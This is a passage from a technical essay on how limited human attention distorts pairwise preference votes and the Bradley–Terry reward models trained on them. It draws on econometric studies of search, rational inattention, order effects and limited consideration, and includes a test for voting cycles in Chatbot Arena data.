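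This test can give a false alarm when some people don't care about the attribute at all. Suppose every evaluator notices every error, but 30% give accuracy three times the weight of clarity and the other 70% give it no weight. For a pair of equally accurate answers, with the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, the usual ratio would be 0.9 and the new one would be 3. The gap would suggest that evaluators were missing errors, although they noticed all of them.

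In an appendix, Abaluck and colleagues suggest a further check for this case. They calculate the ratio of second derivatives twice, swapping the roles of the two options the second time. The two results are the same if everyone is informed but some don't care, and will generally differ if people search in the way the four assumptions describe.

The check wouldn't work for evaluators who vote without verifying anything. If 30% verify both answers and 70% vote on clarity alone, the votes are the same as if everyone knew how accurate both answers were and 70% didn't care. Both versions of the new ratio would be 3. That weight is right for everyone if the 70% would care about accuracy once they knew it, but only for the other 30% if they wouldn't.

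### E-books and hotels

Abaluck and colleagues tested the method in an experiment where they could compare its results with fully informed choices. They gave 196 participants 20 choices each among three e-books selected at random. Participants could see each book's cover, title, author, genre, reader rating and price. Each book had a random discount of up to $10. In five of the choices, participants could see all the discounts. In the other 15, they had to pay between 10 and 50 cents to reveal each discount, and they couldn't choose a book until they had revealed its discount. Each participant had $15 to spend, and the researchers carried out one of each person's choices.

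A dollar off the price is worth as much as a dollar of discount, so a well-informed buyer should weight the two equally, in a ratio of 1.

| Choices and method | Discount weight ÷ price weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts visible, standard method | 1.094 | 0.162 |
| Discounts costly to reveal, standard method | 0.665 | 0.077 |
| Discounts costly to reveal, new method | 1.185 | 0.216 |

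When discounts were costly to reveal, the standard estimate suggested that people gave a dollar of discount about a third less weight than a dollar of price. The new method removed that error using the same choices. It also predicted that people who saw all the discounts would choose books with discounts $0.71 larger on average, and the actual difference was $0.64. An earlier experiment with 93 participants, which Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2023) presented in slides with the same title, gave similar ratios of 0.986, 0.683 and 1.032.

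The estimate depends on whether the researchers average or divide first. As they had specified in advance, they averaged each second derivative over all the menus and then divided one average by the other. Dividing first would give 0.73, close to the standard estimate. The two calculations should agree with unlimited data, but the researchers preferred theirs because the alternative was biased in simulations.

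They then applied the method to 54,648 hotel bookings on the travel website Expedia, each from a list of ten hotels. The results page displayed price, star rating and review score, but customers had to click through or open a map to judge a hotel's location. The researchers had Expedia's own score for each location, which customers couldn't see. They treated each of the four attributes in turn as possibly hidden:

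| Attribute | Visible on the results page | Weight, standard method | Weight, new method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | No | 0.298 | 0.770 (0.548 to 1.107) |
| Price | Yes | −1.085 | −1.192 (−1.352 to −1.044) |
| Review score | Yes | 0.172 | 0.450 (0.083 to 0.641) |
| Stars | Yes | 0.386 | 0.256 (0.088 to 0.380) |

Location was the only attribute for which the two methods differed significantly, so the test correctly identified the one that customers couldn't see at once. Its results for the visible attributes are less convincing, because the weight on the review score also more than doubled, but the new estimate was too imprecise for the difference to be significant. The hotel data also contain no fully informed choices, so they can't confirm that 0.770 is the right weight for location.

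### Using the method on pairs of AI responses

The theorem holds for two options, so it applies to pairwise comparisons. In principle, votes on six versions of a pair are enough to recover the weight on accuracy. A developer could use the original pair, three versions with a single change (B more accurate, A more accurate or A clearer), and two that combine the change to B with each change to A in turn. B must have the better hidden surprise in all six. Accuracy is fairly easy to vary, because replacing a wrong date with the right one, for example, changes nothing that a casual reader would notice. Abaluck and colleagues show that the method still works when accuracy comes only in steps, as with a citation that either exists or doesn't, as long as another attribute varies continuously.

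To recover the weight on accuracy, the developer has to know how accurate each response is. Needing this for every response in the training data would defeat the purpose, but the developer could estimate the weight from a smaller set with planted errors, like the one Findeis and colleagues built. They would still have to assume that the weight is the same for other prompts and errors.

It is harder to ensure that evaluators check an answer before choosing it. The e-book experiment enforced this, but a labelling task usually lets people vote for an answer without opening its sources. Some evaluators may check only the answer they are leaning towards, and switch to the other if they find too many errors. If both answers, A and B, contain more errors than these evaluators expected, the new method will estimate their weight on accuracy as zero, however much they care about it. They respond to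 B's accuracy only if they checked B. In that case they never checked A, so A's accuracy can't change how they respond to B's.

Evaluators may also check the responses in the order they appear on the screen. Abaluck and colleagues extend their method to search results whose position affects which ones people check first, but the extension requires stronger assumptions. When there are only two responses, it can use only the votes in which the more accurate response is in the less prominent position.

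Many evaluators will expect a polished answer to be more accurate, which makes it harder to tell which answer has the better hidden surprise. The method allows for such expectations if the researcher knows how people form them. Otherwise, the safest pairs are those in which the more accurate answer is less polished, as in the coffee example. That answer then has the better hidden surprise however much evaluators rely on polish.

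The method assumes that people have similar preferences, which is more plausible for accuracy than for many other qualities. The basic version gives everyone the same weights. Extensions that let the weight on the hidden attribute vary between people still require everyone to agree on whether the attribute is good or bad. Few evaluators want more false citations, but some like cautious answers and others find them irritating, so the method would be less suitable for measuring the value of caution.

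Another difficulty is that close contests are nearly useless. With full information and a logistic curve, both second derivatives for a pair are proportional to

$$s_B\,(1-s_B)\,(1-2s_B),$$

which is zero when the votes split evenly. The curve is steepest at that point, so a slight change to A barely alters the effect of improving B, and the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. The signal is strongest when one answer gets about 79% of the votes. At the 57:43 split in the coffee example, it is only about a third as strong.

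Even lopsided pairs need many votes. Suppose fully informed evaluators choose B 27% of the time, and correcting an error in either answer changes the log-odds by 1. Correcting B's error then raises B's share by 23 points, or by 15 points if A's error has also been corrected. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 65 votes on each of two versions of the pair for an 80% chance of detecting the 23-point rise. Detecting the difference between 23 and 15 points would take about 900 votes on each of four versions, and would show only that the numerator of the ratio isn't zero.

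Simulations by Abaluck and colleagues also suggest that the ratio is harder to estimate precisely from pairs than from sets of three. They simulated 20,000 choices at a time under three search rules that satisfy their assumptions, with a true ratio of 1. With two options, the standard estimates averaged between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new ones between 0.90 and 1.20, but the new estimates had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.67. With three options, the standard deviations fell to between 0.06 and 0.08. Estimates from a less flexible version of the method varied less for pairs, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.17. In later applications, however, they found that this version became very imprecise when the hidden attribute had little effect on choices. For accuracy, this is most likely when evaluators miss most of the errors.

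Finally, checking a response must reveal its accuracy completely. Rough processing, such as skimming the search results for A's article, violates this. If everyone checks both answers but takes in only a tenth of the difference in accuracy, they will vote like fully informed evaluators who care a tenth as much about accuracy. Their votes will pass the test for full information, but the new ratio will be a tenth of its true value, because it too recovers only the product $mw$, not $w$ itself.

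## What does a Bradley–Terry model learn when attention is costly?

An evaluator who skims the search results for A's article has decided how much effort to spend as well as which answer to prefer, because the likely gain from reading further may not seem worth the time. The attention multiplier is based on rational inattention, a theory from the economist Christopher Sims that treats the amount of checking as part of the choice. The theory predicts how votes depend on informed rewards when evaluators process the evidence only roughly. The methods based on unequal reactions and on search can fail in that case.

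### Deciding how much to learn

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to choices from a menu. A person starts with beliefs about how good each option might be. Before choosing, they can look into any question as deeply as they like, at a cost proportional to the information they gain, measured as the expected reduction in their uncertainty. Settling a question with two equally likely answers yields one bit, so the cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person expects to ask.

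Someone who follows the best strategy learns only what can affect their choice. An evaluator who would reject A over one fabricated source has no reason to look for a second. The information they gain therefore equals the information their choice reveals about the facts, and the probability of choosing each response in each possible state of the facts fully describes the strategy.

Write $s$ for a possible state of the facts, such as A's article being fabricated, and $g(s)$ for the probability that the evaluator gives it beforehand. Let $u_j(s)$ be the value of response $j$ in that state, $P_j(s)$ the chance that the evaluator chooses it, and $\bar P_j$ the average of that chance over all the states. The evaluator maximises

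$$\sum_s g(s)\sum_j P_j(s)\,u_j(s)\;-\;\lambda\sum_s g(s)\sum_j P_j(s)\log\frac{P_j(s)}{\bar P_j}.$$

The first part is the expected value of the chosen response. The second is the information gained, multiplied by its unit cost $\lambda$.

To find the best strategy for a pair, consider moving a sliver of probability from A to B in one state. Per unit moved, the expected value rises by $g(s)[u_B(s)-u_A(s)]$, while the cost rises by $\lambda g(s)$ times

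$$\log\frac{P_B(s)}{\bar P_B}-\log\frac{P_A(s)}{\bar P_A}.$$

The move also changes the averages $\bar P_A$ and $\bar P_B$, but their effects on the cost cancel. If the evaluator sometimes chooses each response, the gain must equal the extra cost at the best strategy, so

$$\log\frac{P_B(s)}{P_A(s)}=\log\frac{\bar P_B}{\bar P_A}+\frac{u_B(s)-u_A(s)}{\lambda}.$$

This is Matějka and McKay's logit rule for two options. The first term reflects prior beliefs and is the same in every state. The difference in value is divided by the cost of information, $\lambda$. If the two responses seem interchangeable beforehand, the first term is zero and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with every reward divided by $\lambda$.

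Suppose an evaluator expects one cited article in ten to be fabricated. If A's article is fabricated, B is better by 3, as in the coffee example. If it is genuine, A is better by 1.

| Unit cost of information | Chance of choosing B if A's article is fabricated | Chance of choosing B if it is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 72% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |

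At an attention cost of 1, B gets 72% of the votes when the article is fabricated. The difference in value alone would give B 95%, but the evaluator expects most articles to be genuine, which lowers the log-odds of choosing B by 2.1. At a cost of 1.5, A wins most of the votes despite its fabricated source. At a cost of 2, the evaluator always chooses A without checking anything.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) shows that an evaluator choosing between A and B always picks A without checking if and only if $e^{(u_B-u_A)/\lambda}$, averaged over the evaluator's beliefs, is at most 1. In the example, that happens once the attention cost $\lambda$ reaches about 1.97.

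### Visible and hidden qualities

Kristensen and Zhu divide the value of each option into a part people know at the start and a part they can learn only through costly attention. Clarity can be treated as the first part and accuracy as the second. Suppose fully informed evaluators would weight the two qualities equally, and evaluators initially think answers A and B are equally likely to lead in accuracy by 3. The information cost is 10, which gives an attention multiplier of 0.1, as in the coffee example. B is actually more accurate, but A may be slightly clearer.

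| A's lead in clarity | Share choosing B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 34% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.45 | 0% |

A lead of 0.1 in clarity is enough to give A the majority, even though B is better by 2.9 overall. Evaluators see the difference in clarity without effort, so it affects both what they check and which answer they choose when in doubt. A's lead in clarity lowers B's log-odds by 0.46. Making B more accurate by 0.1, without changing what evaluators expect, would raise them by only 0.01. For small changes, a Bradley–Terry model would give clarity about 46 times the weight of accuracy.

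The exact figures depend on the theory's measure of information, which assumes that equal reductions in uncertainty take equal effort. In practice, some facts are much easier to check than others. The theory also assumes that incomplete information is the only source of randomness. Real evaluators would probably differ in taste too, which would weaken the effect of a small advantage in clarity.

Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying every value by a constant has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by that constant, so choices reveal values only relative to that cost. If each extra unit of information costs more than the one before, the rule still holds for a given choice, with the cost of the last unit in place of $\lambda$.

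### Inattention that looks like taste

In a random utility model, people know how much they value each option, and their choices look random because researchers cannot observe everything that affects those values. The Bradley–Terry model is one example. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) proves that for every random utility model in a broad class, some rational inattention model gives the same choice probabilities, and that every rational inattention model in a matching class has a random utility counterpart.

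The proof works by changing how the theory measures information. Matějka and McKay's measure corresponds to independent Gumbel errors. Other measures correspond to normal errors, as in Thurstone's model, or to errors that are correlated across options. Prior beliefs become a constant that shifts each option's utility. An option the person never chooses gets a utility of minus infinity.

When beliefs and the menu are fixed, choices alone therefore cannot show whether people were poorly informed or had varied tastes. A more flexible curve than the logistic would not help, because it would have both interpretations too. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, likewise writes that standard choice data conflate utilities with perceptions.

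Fosgerau and colleagues give an example in which people choose some options more often only because they are easier to learn about. The values of five options are drawn from the same distribution, and the options are split into a group of three and a group of two. A person who studies one option also learns something about the others in its group, as someone inspecting a vegetable at a supermarket learns how fresh the rest are likely to be. On average, the person chooses each option in the group of three 22% of the time and each in the group of two 17%. Anyone who assumed full attention would conclude that the options in the larger group were better.

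The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states the equivalence for one given set of beliefs. The equivalence can fail when the menu changes, as in an example from Matějka and McKay. Suppose one option is always worth ½ and a second is worth 0 with probability 75% and 1 otherwise. If information costs 1, checking isn't worthwhile, and the person always takes the certain ½. If a third option is added that is worth 5 when the second is worth 0 and −5 when the second is worth 1, checking becomes worthwhile, and the person chooses the second option about 25% of the time.

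In a random utility model, adding an option can't raise another option's share, so data like these would count against such a model. Under monotonic attention, however, the same rise would be evidence that the second option is better than the third, even though the third is better three times in four in this example. Forced choices between pairs can't provide either kind of evidence.

Kristensen and Zhu show that the cost of information can be identified if the uncertain part of an option's value changes by a known amount while beliefs and the visible part stay the same. The cost is then the change in value divided by the change in log-odds. For example, if an informed difference rises from 1 to 3 and the log-odds rise from 0.1 to 0.3, the cost is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10. But a developer who trains a reward model usually knows the informed differences only in tests with known answers. Kristensen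 and Zhu also find that very little can be learned without exclusion restrictions or much known structure.

### What Xing derives and what Xing assumes

Xing's formula for the log-odds of a choice, $\eta+\beta\Delta$, has the same form as the logit rule, with $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$ and $\eta$ as the rule's first term. Xing describes it as motivated by rational inattention rather than derived from it, because it goes beyond the theory in several ways.

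The logit rule applies to one state of the facts at a time, so the formula is exact when every vote concerns the same pair and the evaluators share the same beliefs and costs. It need not hold for an average over many pairs. In the table with the fabricated article, an evaluator with a cost of 1 chooses B 11% of the time overall, but putting the average difference in value (0.6 in A's favour) into the formula would predict only 6%.

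Xing also lets the default tendency include habits, such as favouring the first response or a familiar format. In the theory, the default tendency comes only from beliefs and the cost of information, and it changes with that cost. In the same table, raising the cost from 1 to 1.5 moves the default tendency from −2.1 to −2.7.

Xing's formula lets the multiplier vary from pair to pair, which in the theory means that the information cost varies too. Finally, Xing assumes that evaluators care about what the developer wants them to judge. If a paid evaluator mostly wants to finish quickly, or gives style more weight than the instructions call for, $\Delta$ is no longer the difference the developer is trying to learn.

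Xing's results about reward models follow from the formula alone, so they would still hold if evaluators were inattentive because they were tired or careless, without calculating how much effort to make.

### When no set of scores can fit

Suppose evaluators compare three responses to one prompt in all three pairs, and write $\ell_{ij}$ for the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$. Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle. For three responses, the condition is

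$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0.$$

If the log-odds are differences in scores, they sum to zero around any cycle. For three responses, $(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can give one response a score of zero and score every other response by adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the zero-scored response. Every chain gives the same total, so the scores are consistent.

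The log-odds satisfy the condition if every pair has the same multiplier and no default tendency, because they are then the informed differences multiplied by a constant. They generally do not satisfy it if the multiplier varies between pairs.

Even when the condition holds, the scores may not measure value. Suppose evaluators favour familiar formats, so that each response $i$ gets a fixed bonus $b_i$ from its formatting and the default tendency for a pair is $b_i-b_j$. With a constant multiplier, scores of $\beta R_i+b_i$, where $R_i$ is the informed reward, fit every choice perfectly. But the reward model would rank a familiar-looking response above a better one whenever the difference in bonus exceeded $\beta$ times the difference in reward.

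Most reward-modelling datasets contain no cycles to check, because they have only one pair per prompt.

### Every majority right and the ranking wrong

A Bradley–Terry model still produces scores when the cycle condition fails, and Xing shows that those scores can rank the responses wrongly even if most evaluators choose the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, the informed rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Imagine that C is a copy of B with an obvious mistake, while A takes such a different approach that evaluators find it hard to compare with either. The multiplier is then high for B against C and low for the other pairs. At one of the scales that Xing considers, the votes are as follows:

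| Pair | Informed difference | Multiplier | Log-odds | Share choosing the first | Share that the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The log-odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores can fit all three pairs. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, training finds the scores for which each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Out of 100 votes on each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. Setting C's score to zero, the conditions for A and B are

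$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)+\sigma(r_A)=1.20,\qquad \sigma(r_B-r_A)+\sigma(r_B)=1.28.$$

The solution is about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the model ranks B, the second-best response, first. B leads because evaluators easily spot C's mistake, which has nothing to do with how B compares with A.

Xing also derives an approximation for votes that are close to even. The fitted scores are those whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds, by least squares, with each pair weighted by how often evaluators compare it. In the example, this gives

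$$2r_A-r_B=0.8,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=1.6,$$

and scores of 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, in the same order as the exact solution.

Because of the weights, the ranking depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If the developer gathered half as many votes on B against C as on each of the other pairs, the fitted model would put A first, even though no evaluator had changed their mind. More votes in the original proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

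### Why any ranking can fit the votes

The individual majorities in that example are correct, so a different method of analysis could have recovered the ranking. Xing shows that no method can do so in general if the default tendencies are unknown. Choose any rewards $v_i$ and any multipliers $\beta_{ij}$ that are not negative, and set the default tendency for each pair to

$$\eta_{ij}=\ell_{ij}-\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

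Substituting this into the formula gives back $\ell_{ij}$, so the chosen rewards fit the data perfectly. For example, the coffee votes have log-odds of 0.3 in B's favour. A reward for A that is 5 higher than B's, with a multiplier of 1, fits these votes if the default tendency towards B is 5.3.

Rational inattention does not rule out that explanation. It would apply to evaluators who began about 99% sure that B was better by 5, with a 1% chance that A was better by 5, and who faced an information cost of 1. When A was better by 5, 57% of them would still choose B. Every default tendency is consistent with some set of beliefs, so the theory narrows the possibilities only if the developer knows something about what evaluators expected.

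Setting the default tendencies to zero makes it possible to recover the order of the responses. Since attention multipliers can't be negative, any majority must then favour the better response. From the three majorities in the ranking example, we would correctly rank A first, B second and C third. The sizes of the gaps remain unknown, because any positive gap fits the data if the multiplier equals the log-odds divided by that gap. An exact 50:50 split leaves even the order unknown, since a multiplier of zero fits any difference.

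The votes could contradict the assumption of zero defaults only if the majorities formed a cycle, and one pair per prompt can't produce a cycle. The assumption is also least plausible where attention matters most. Hiding the models' names and randomising the order make the responses interchangeable before an evaluator reads them, but not once the evaluator sees that one is clearer. In the example with visible clarity, a lead of only 0.1 created a default tendency of 0.45 towards A and gave the worse answer the majority.

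### One measurement per vote

Xing reaches a similar conclusion by calculating how much information each vote contains about the unknown quantities. Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how sharply data distinguish one value of an unknown from slightly different values. If the default tendency is known but $\Delta$ and $\beta$ are not, the information in one vote is

$$q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}\beta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2\end{pmatrix},$$

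where $q$ is the probability of choosing B. The second row of the matrix is a multiple of the first, so its rank is at most one. A vote, in other words, measures a single combination of the two unknowns. If $\Delta$ rises by a tiny percentage and $\beta$ falls by the same percentage, their product stays the same and so does the chance of every possible vote. Repeating the comparison makes the product more precise without separating its factors. When the default tendency is unknown as well, each vote still measures only one combination, now of three unknowns.

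A 50:50 split can therefore mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that evaluators missed a large difference between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote on an evenly split pair provides more information about the reward difference than a vote on a lopsided one, so a developer might spend the labelling budget on pairs that the reward model scores similarly. If the scores are similar because nobody notices how the responses differ, the votes are random and collecting more of them provides no information about value.

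With a known multiplier and no default tendency, the information about $\Delta$ in one vote is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$. Halving attention therefore cuts it to about a quarter when the votes are close to even. Xing uses this to bound the number of votes needed to find out which response is better. If the informed difference is $\delta$ in one direction or the other, and the chance of picking the wrong response must be at most $\alpha$, the number of votes $n$ must satisfy

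$$n\ge\frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

For a difference of 3, a multiplier of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the bound implies that any method needs at least 36 votes. With a multiplier of 0.05, the minimum is 144. By a standard calculation, counting the majority would take about 120 votes in the first case and 480 in the second.

Slower, more careful labelling can reduce total working time. If evaluators could double their multiplier by spending twice as long on each comparison, the developer would need a quarter as many votes, so the total time would fall by half. This assumes that evaluators use the extra time to notice the relevant differences, and that no default tendency outweighs those differences, since otherwise more votes would only confirm the wrong answer.

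Xing shows that the bound still applies when a developer is trying to identify the right reward function among many candidates and can choose each comparison based on earlier answers. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, each of which scores one response 3 higher than the other in every comparison. To identify the right one nine times out of ten, the developer needs at least 124 votes with a multiplier of 0.1, and at least 492 with a multiplier of 0.05.

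### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for violations of the cycle condition in 57,477 public votes from Chatbot Arena, each comparing two chatbots. The test treats each chatbot as an item with one score and combines votes from many people and prompts. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and used the largest connected group. This left 32 chatbots, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, with 43 independent cycles.

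Xing then found the Bradley–Terry scores that came closest to the observed log-odds and measured the share of variation in the log-odds that they could not explain. This cyclic share was 4.2%. Some cycles would appear by chance even if scores described voters perfectly, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair. The simulated cyclic share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in 5% of simulations. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008.

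The votes therefore contain small cycles that are unlikely to come from sampling noise. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. In the three-response example, where the fitted model ranked the wrong response first, the cyclic share is 31%. A small cyclic share could still reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores, but there is no sign in these data that cycles distort the ranking as a whole.

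The result holds when the minimum is 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side, which pulls the log-odds towards zero. The p-value then rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant when Xing also includes pairs with fewer votes. The treatment of ties matters because voters could have chosen a tie either because they found the answers equally good or because they couldn't tell which was better.

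Xing also split the votes by subject. If inattention causes the cycles, they should be more common where answers are harder to evaluate. The cyclic share was 8.1% for coding, compared with 4.5% expected from noise, but with so few votes the difference could be chance (p = 0.088). For creative prompts, the share was 4.1%, compared with an expected 2.9%, and for mathematics there was no excess. The mathematics result fits the explanation poorly, since mathematical answers can also be hard to check.

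Xing acknowledges that pooling people and prompts can create cycles without any inattention. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Even if they all read everything, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds are 0.69 for each pair and add up to 2.1. Cycles could also arise if the models had different strengths and voters asked different kinds of questions about different pairs. The test covers only the pairs that Chatbot Arena chose to show often enough.

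Inattention can also occur without producing cycles. If every voter overlooked false citations and rewarded fluency to the same degree, one score per model would describe the votes perfectly, and the most fluent model would rank first. The cyclic share therefore cannot measure how much voters missed.

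## Which changes to the labelling task separate attention from value?

More votes under the same conditions can't separate attention from value, so a developer has to change the conditions, for example by swapping the order of the answers, allowing more time, paying for accuracy or pointing out an error. Such a change helps if it affects only attention or only value. Assuming that it does is the kind of exclusion restriction that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tried to avoid. The developer can rarely confirm this assumption from the votes, and so has to justify it separately for each change.

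### Advertising and personal computers

The classic exclusion restriction involves advertising. In the late 1990s, the 15 largest U.S. sellers of personal computers introduced about 200 new products a year, far more than most buyers could follow. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the U.S. Personal Computer Industry*, assumed that advertising affects which computers people know about but not how much they would like them. People who watch little television are less likely to learn about a computer from a television campaign, so Goeree combined sales and advertising records with a survey of people's media habits.

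Goeree estimated that the typical computer sold for 19% more than it cost to produce. The estimate was only 5% in a model where buyers knew about every computer. Buyers who know few alternatives are less likely to switch when a price rises, which lets firms charge more.

The standard objection is that advertising may also make people want the product. Suppose a campaign raises a computer's share of purchases from 10% to 20%. We can't tell from sales alone whether more people knew about the computer or more of those who knew about it wanted it. Awareness may have doubled from 20% to 40%, with half of those aware buying it before and after the campaign, or it may have stayed at 40% while the share of them who bought it rose from 25% to 50%.

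The layout of a labelling task may satisfy the restriction better than advertising does, because evaluators have little reason to value an answer more when it is easier to open. Suppose they choose B 45% of the time when both answers are on one screen, and 30% of the time when they must click to see B. If the layout affects only whether they read B, requiring the click cuts the share who read it by a third. Like equal improvements to both answers, this comparison shows how much attention changed but not its level. To find the level, we would also need a layout that makes everyone read both answers.

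### Improving one answer until its share stops rising

A variable that changes value but not attention can reveal the level. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, use prices in this way. In the simplest case, customers choose between two insurance plans. Everyone considers the plan with more cover, and a share $\varphi$ also considers a cheaper plan with less cover. As insurance gets more expensive, more people would prefer the cheaper plan. If $F(x)$ is the share who would prefer it at price level $x$, then

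$$P(\text{cheaper plan} \mid x) = \varphi\,F(x).$$

Once insurance is so expensive that everyone would prefer less cover, $F(x)$ equals 1 and the cheaper plan's share equals $\varphi$. Dividing its share at any other price by $\varphi$ gives the proportion who would prefer it at that price. The argument makes four demands on the data:

- Prices vary independently of customers' preferences.
- They vary far enough that everyone who considers the cheaper plan eventually chooses it.
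- Whether customers consider the plan doesn't depend on their preferences.
- Whether they consider it doesn't depend on the price.

For the coffee question, suppose everyone reads A but only some evaluators go on to read B. A developer could keep A fixed and show different random groups of evaluators increasingly better versions of B. The improvements should be obvious to anyone who reads B but invisible before it is opened, so that they can't affect who opens it. If the share choosing B rises from 45% and levels off at 60%, then 60% of evaluators read B, and 75% of those readers (45/60) preferred the original B to A.

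If the developer's best B gets only 54% of the votes, the share who read it could be from 54% to 100%, which would mean that between 45% and 83% of readers preferred the original. Barseghyan and colleagues derive the same kind of bound for insurance when prices don't vary enough.

The requirement that attention be unrelated to preference is harder to meet. Evaluators who like A a lot may be more likely to stop reading before they open B. In the example, the 40% who never opened B might all have preferred A, or all have preferred B, so between 45% and 85% of the whole group could prefer the original B. Barseghyan and colleagues show that identification from two options fails completely if attention can depend on preference without restriction. Identification is still possible under some simple forms of dependence, such as a single jump in attention at some level of risk aversion.

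Attention appeared to depend on preference in a study of households' choices of insurance deductibles. In one version of the study's model, households that were indifferent to risk considered each of the safer options 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did.

Barseghyan and colleagues can allow any relation between attention and preference if there are at least three options, each option has its own price variation, and everyone considers at least two options. In a pairwise comparison, the last condition would mean that everyone considers both options, which rules out limited attention by assumption.

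The method also uses a formula that gives, for any prices and deductibles, the level of risk aversion at which a customer is indifferent between two plans. Nobody has such a formula for prose, so a developer could find out how many evaluators read B and what those readers preferred, but not the distribution of weights behind their preferences. The plateau also includes, as fully attentive, evaluators who read both answers but miss the false citation.

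### Swapping the order

Order is the easiest thing to change, and it has a strong claim to leave value alone, because an answer is no better for appearing first. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that vary with arbitrary features of this kind. Suppose a developer shows the coffee answers in random order, and 80% of evaluators choose A when it comes first but only 50% when it comes second. If order sometimes attracts people to the first answer but never repels them from it, there are three kinds of evaluator:

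| Kind of evaluator | Choice when A is first | Choice when B is first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A regardless | A | A | 50% |
| Chooses B regardless | B | B | 20% |
| Follows the order | A | B | 30% |

The 50% who choose A when it comes second would also choose it when it comes first. Likewise, the 20% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. We can calculate these shares even though each evaluator votes only once and we can't tell which evaluators follow the order.

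In their 2018 working paper, Goldin and Reck also assume that people who choose the same option in both conditions really prefer it. Under this assumption, 50 of the 70 consistent evaluators, or 71%, prefer A. The votes don't show what the order-followers prefer, so the share of all evaluators who prefer A lies between 50% and 80%. If order-followers have the same preferences as the rest, that share is also 71%.

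The bounds widen if some evaluators choose whichever answer comes second. If 10% do, the same votes imply that 40% always choose A, 10% always choose B and 40% choose whichever comes first, so 80% of consistent evaluators prefer A. If we don't know how many choose whichever comes second, at least 71% of consistent evaluators prefer A, but the share of all evaluators who prefer A could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Most evaluators could therefore prefer B even though A gets at least half the votes in either order.

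Goldin and Reck also show why order-followers may differ from everyone else. At a large American firm, 49% of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up, and 86% took part when the firm enrolled them automatically. Among the 63% whose decision didn't depend on the default, 78% preferred to take part. But groups of employees who were more easily swayed by the default seemed less keen on the plan. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to take part. The estimate was 69% under a model in which people followed the default when they had little at stake.

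Developers usually average the votes over the two orders, which gives A 65% in the coffee example. This removes any advantage A gets from its position, but it also splits the order-followers evenly, which moves A's share towards 50%. A Bradley–Terry model would put A ahead by 0.62 in log-odds, compared with 0.92 among consistent evaluators.

In Xing's formula, order instead pushes everyone equally toward the first option. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.39 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. Averaging them cancels the push and leaves 0.69, which corresponds to a 67% share for A. We can't tell from two vote shares whether order influences everyone slightly or determines the choice for 30% of people. AI judges' verdicts often change with the order, and a developer can run the same judge on both orders to see which choices change. People, however, may remember the pair, and Goldin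 and Reck warn that seeing one version first can affect the next choice.

The attention multiplier remains whichever calculation we use, so the 0.69 is still $\beta\Delta$. Evaluators who never check citations may choose the fluent answer in both orders. Goldin and Reck give a similar example in which people are biased towards immediate rewards whichever option is the default. They choose consistently, but some of them choose the wrong option.

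### More time or higher pay

Extra time may reach the multiplier itself. Suppose that 57% of evaluators choose B after one minute with the coffee answers and 71% do after five minutes, with the order effect already removed. The log-odds rise from 0.3 to 0.9. If time changes attention but not value, then

$$\frac{\beta_{5}\,\Delta}{\beta_{1}\,\Delta}=\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3,$$

so the multiplier tripled. It may have risen from 0.1 to 0.3, with an informed difference of 3, or from 0.33 to 1, with an informed difference of 0.9. Adding a ten-minute group and a twenty-minute group wouldn't settle this. We could always double $\Delta$ and halve every multiplier without changing a single predicted vote.

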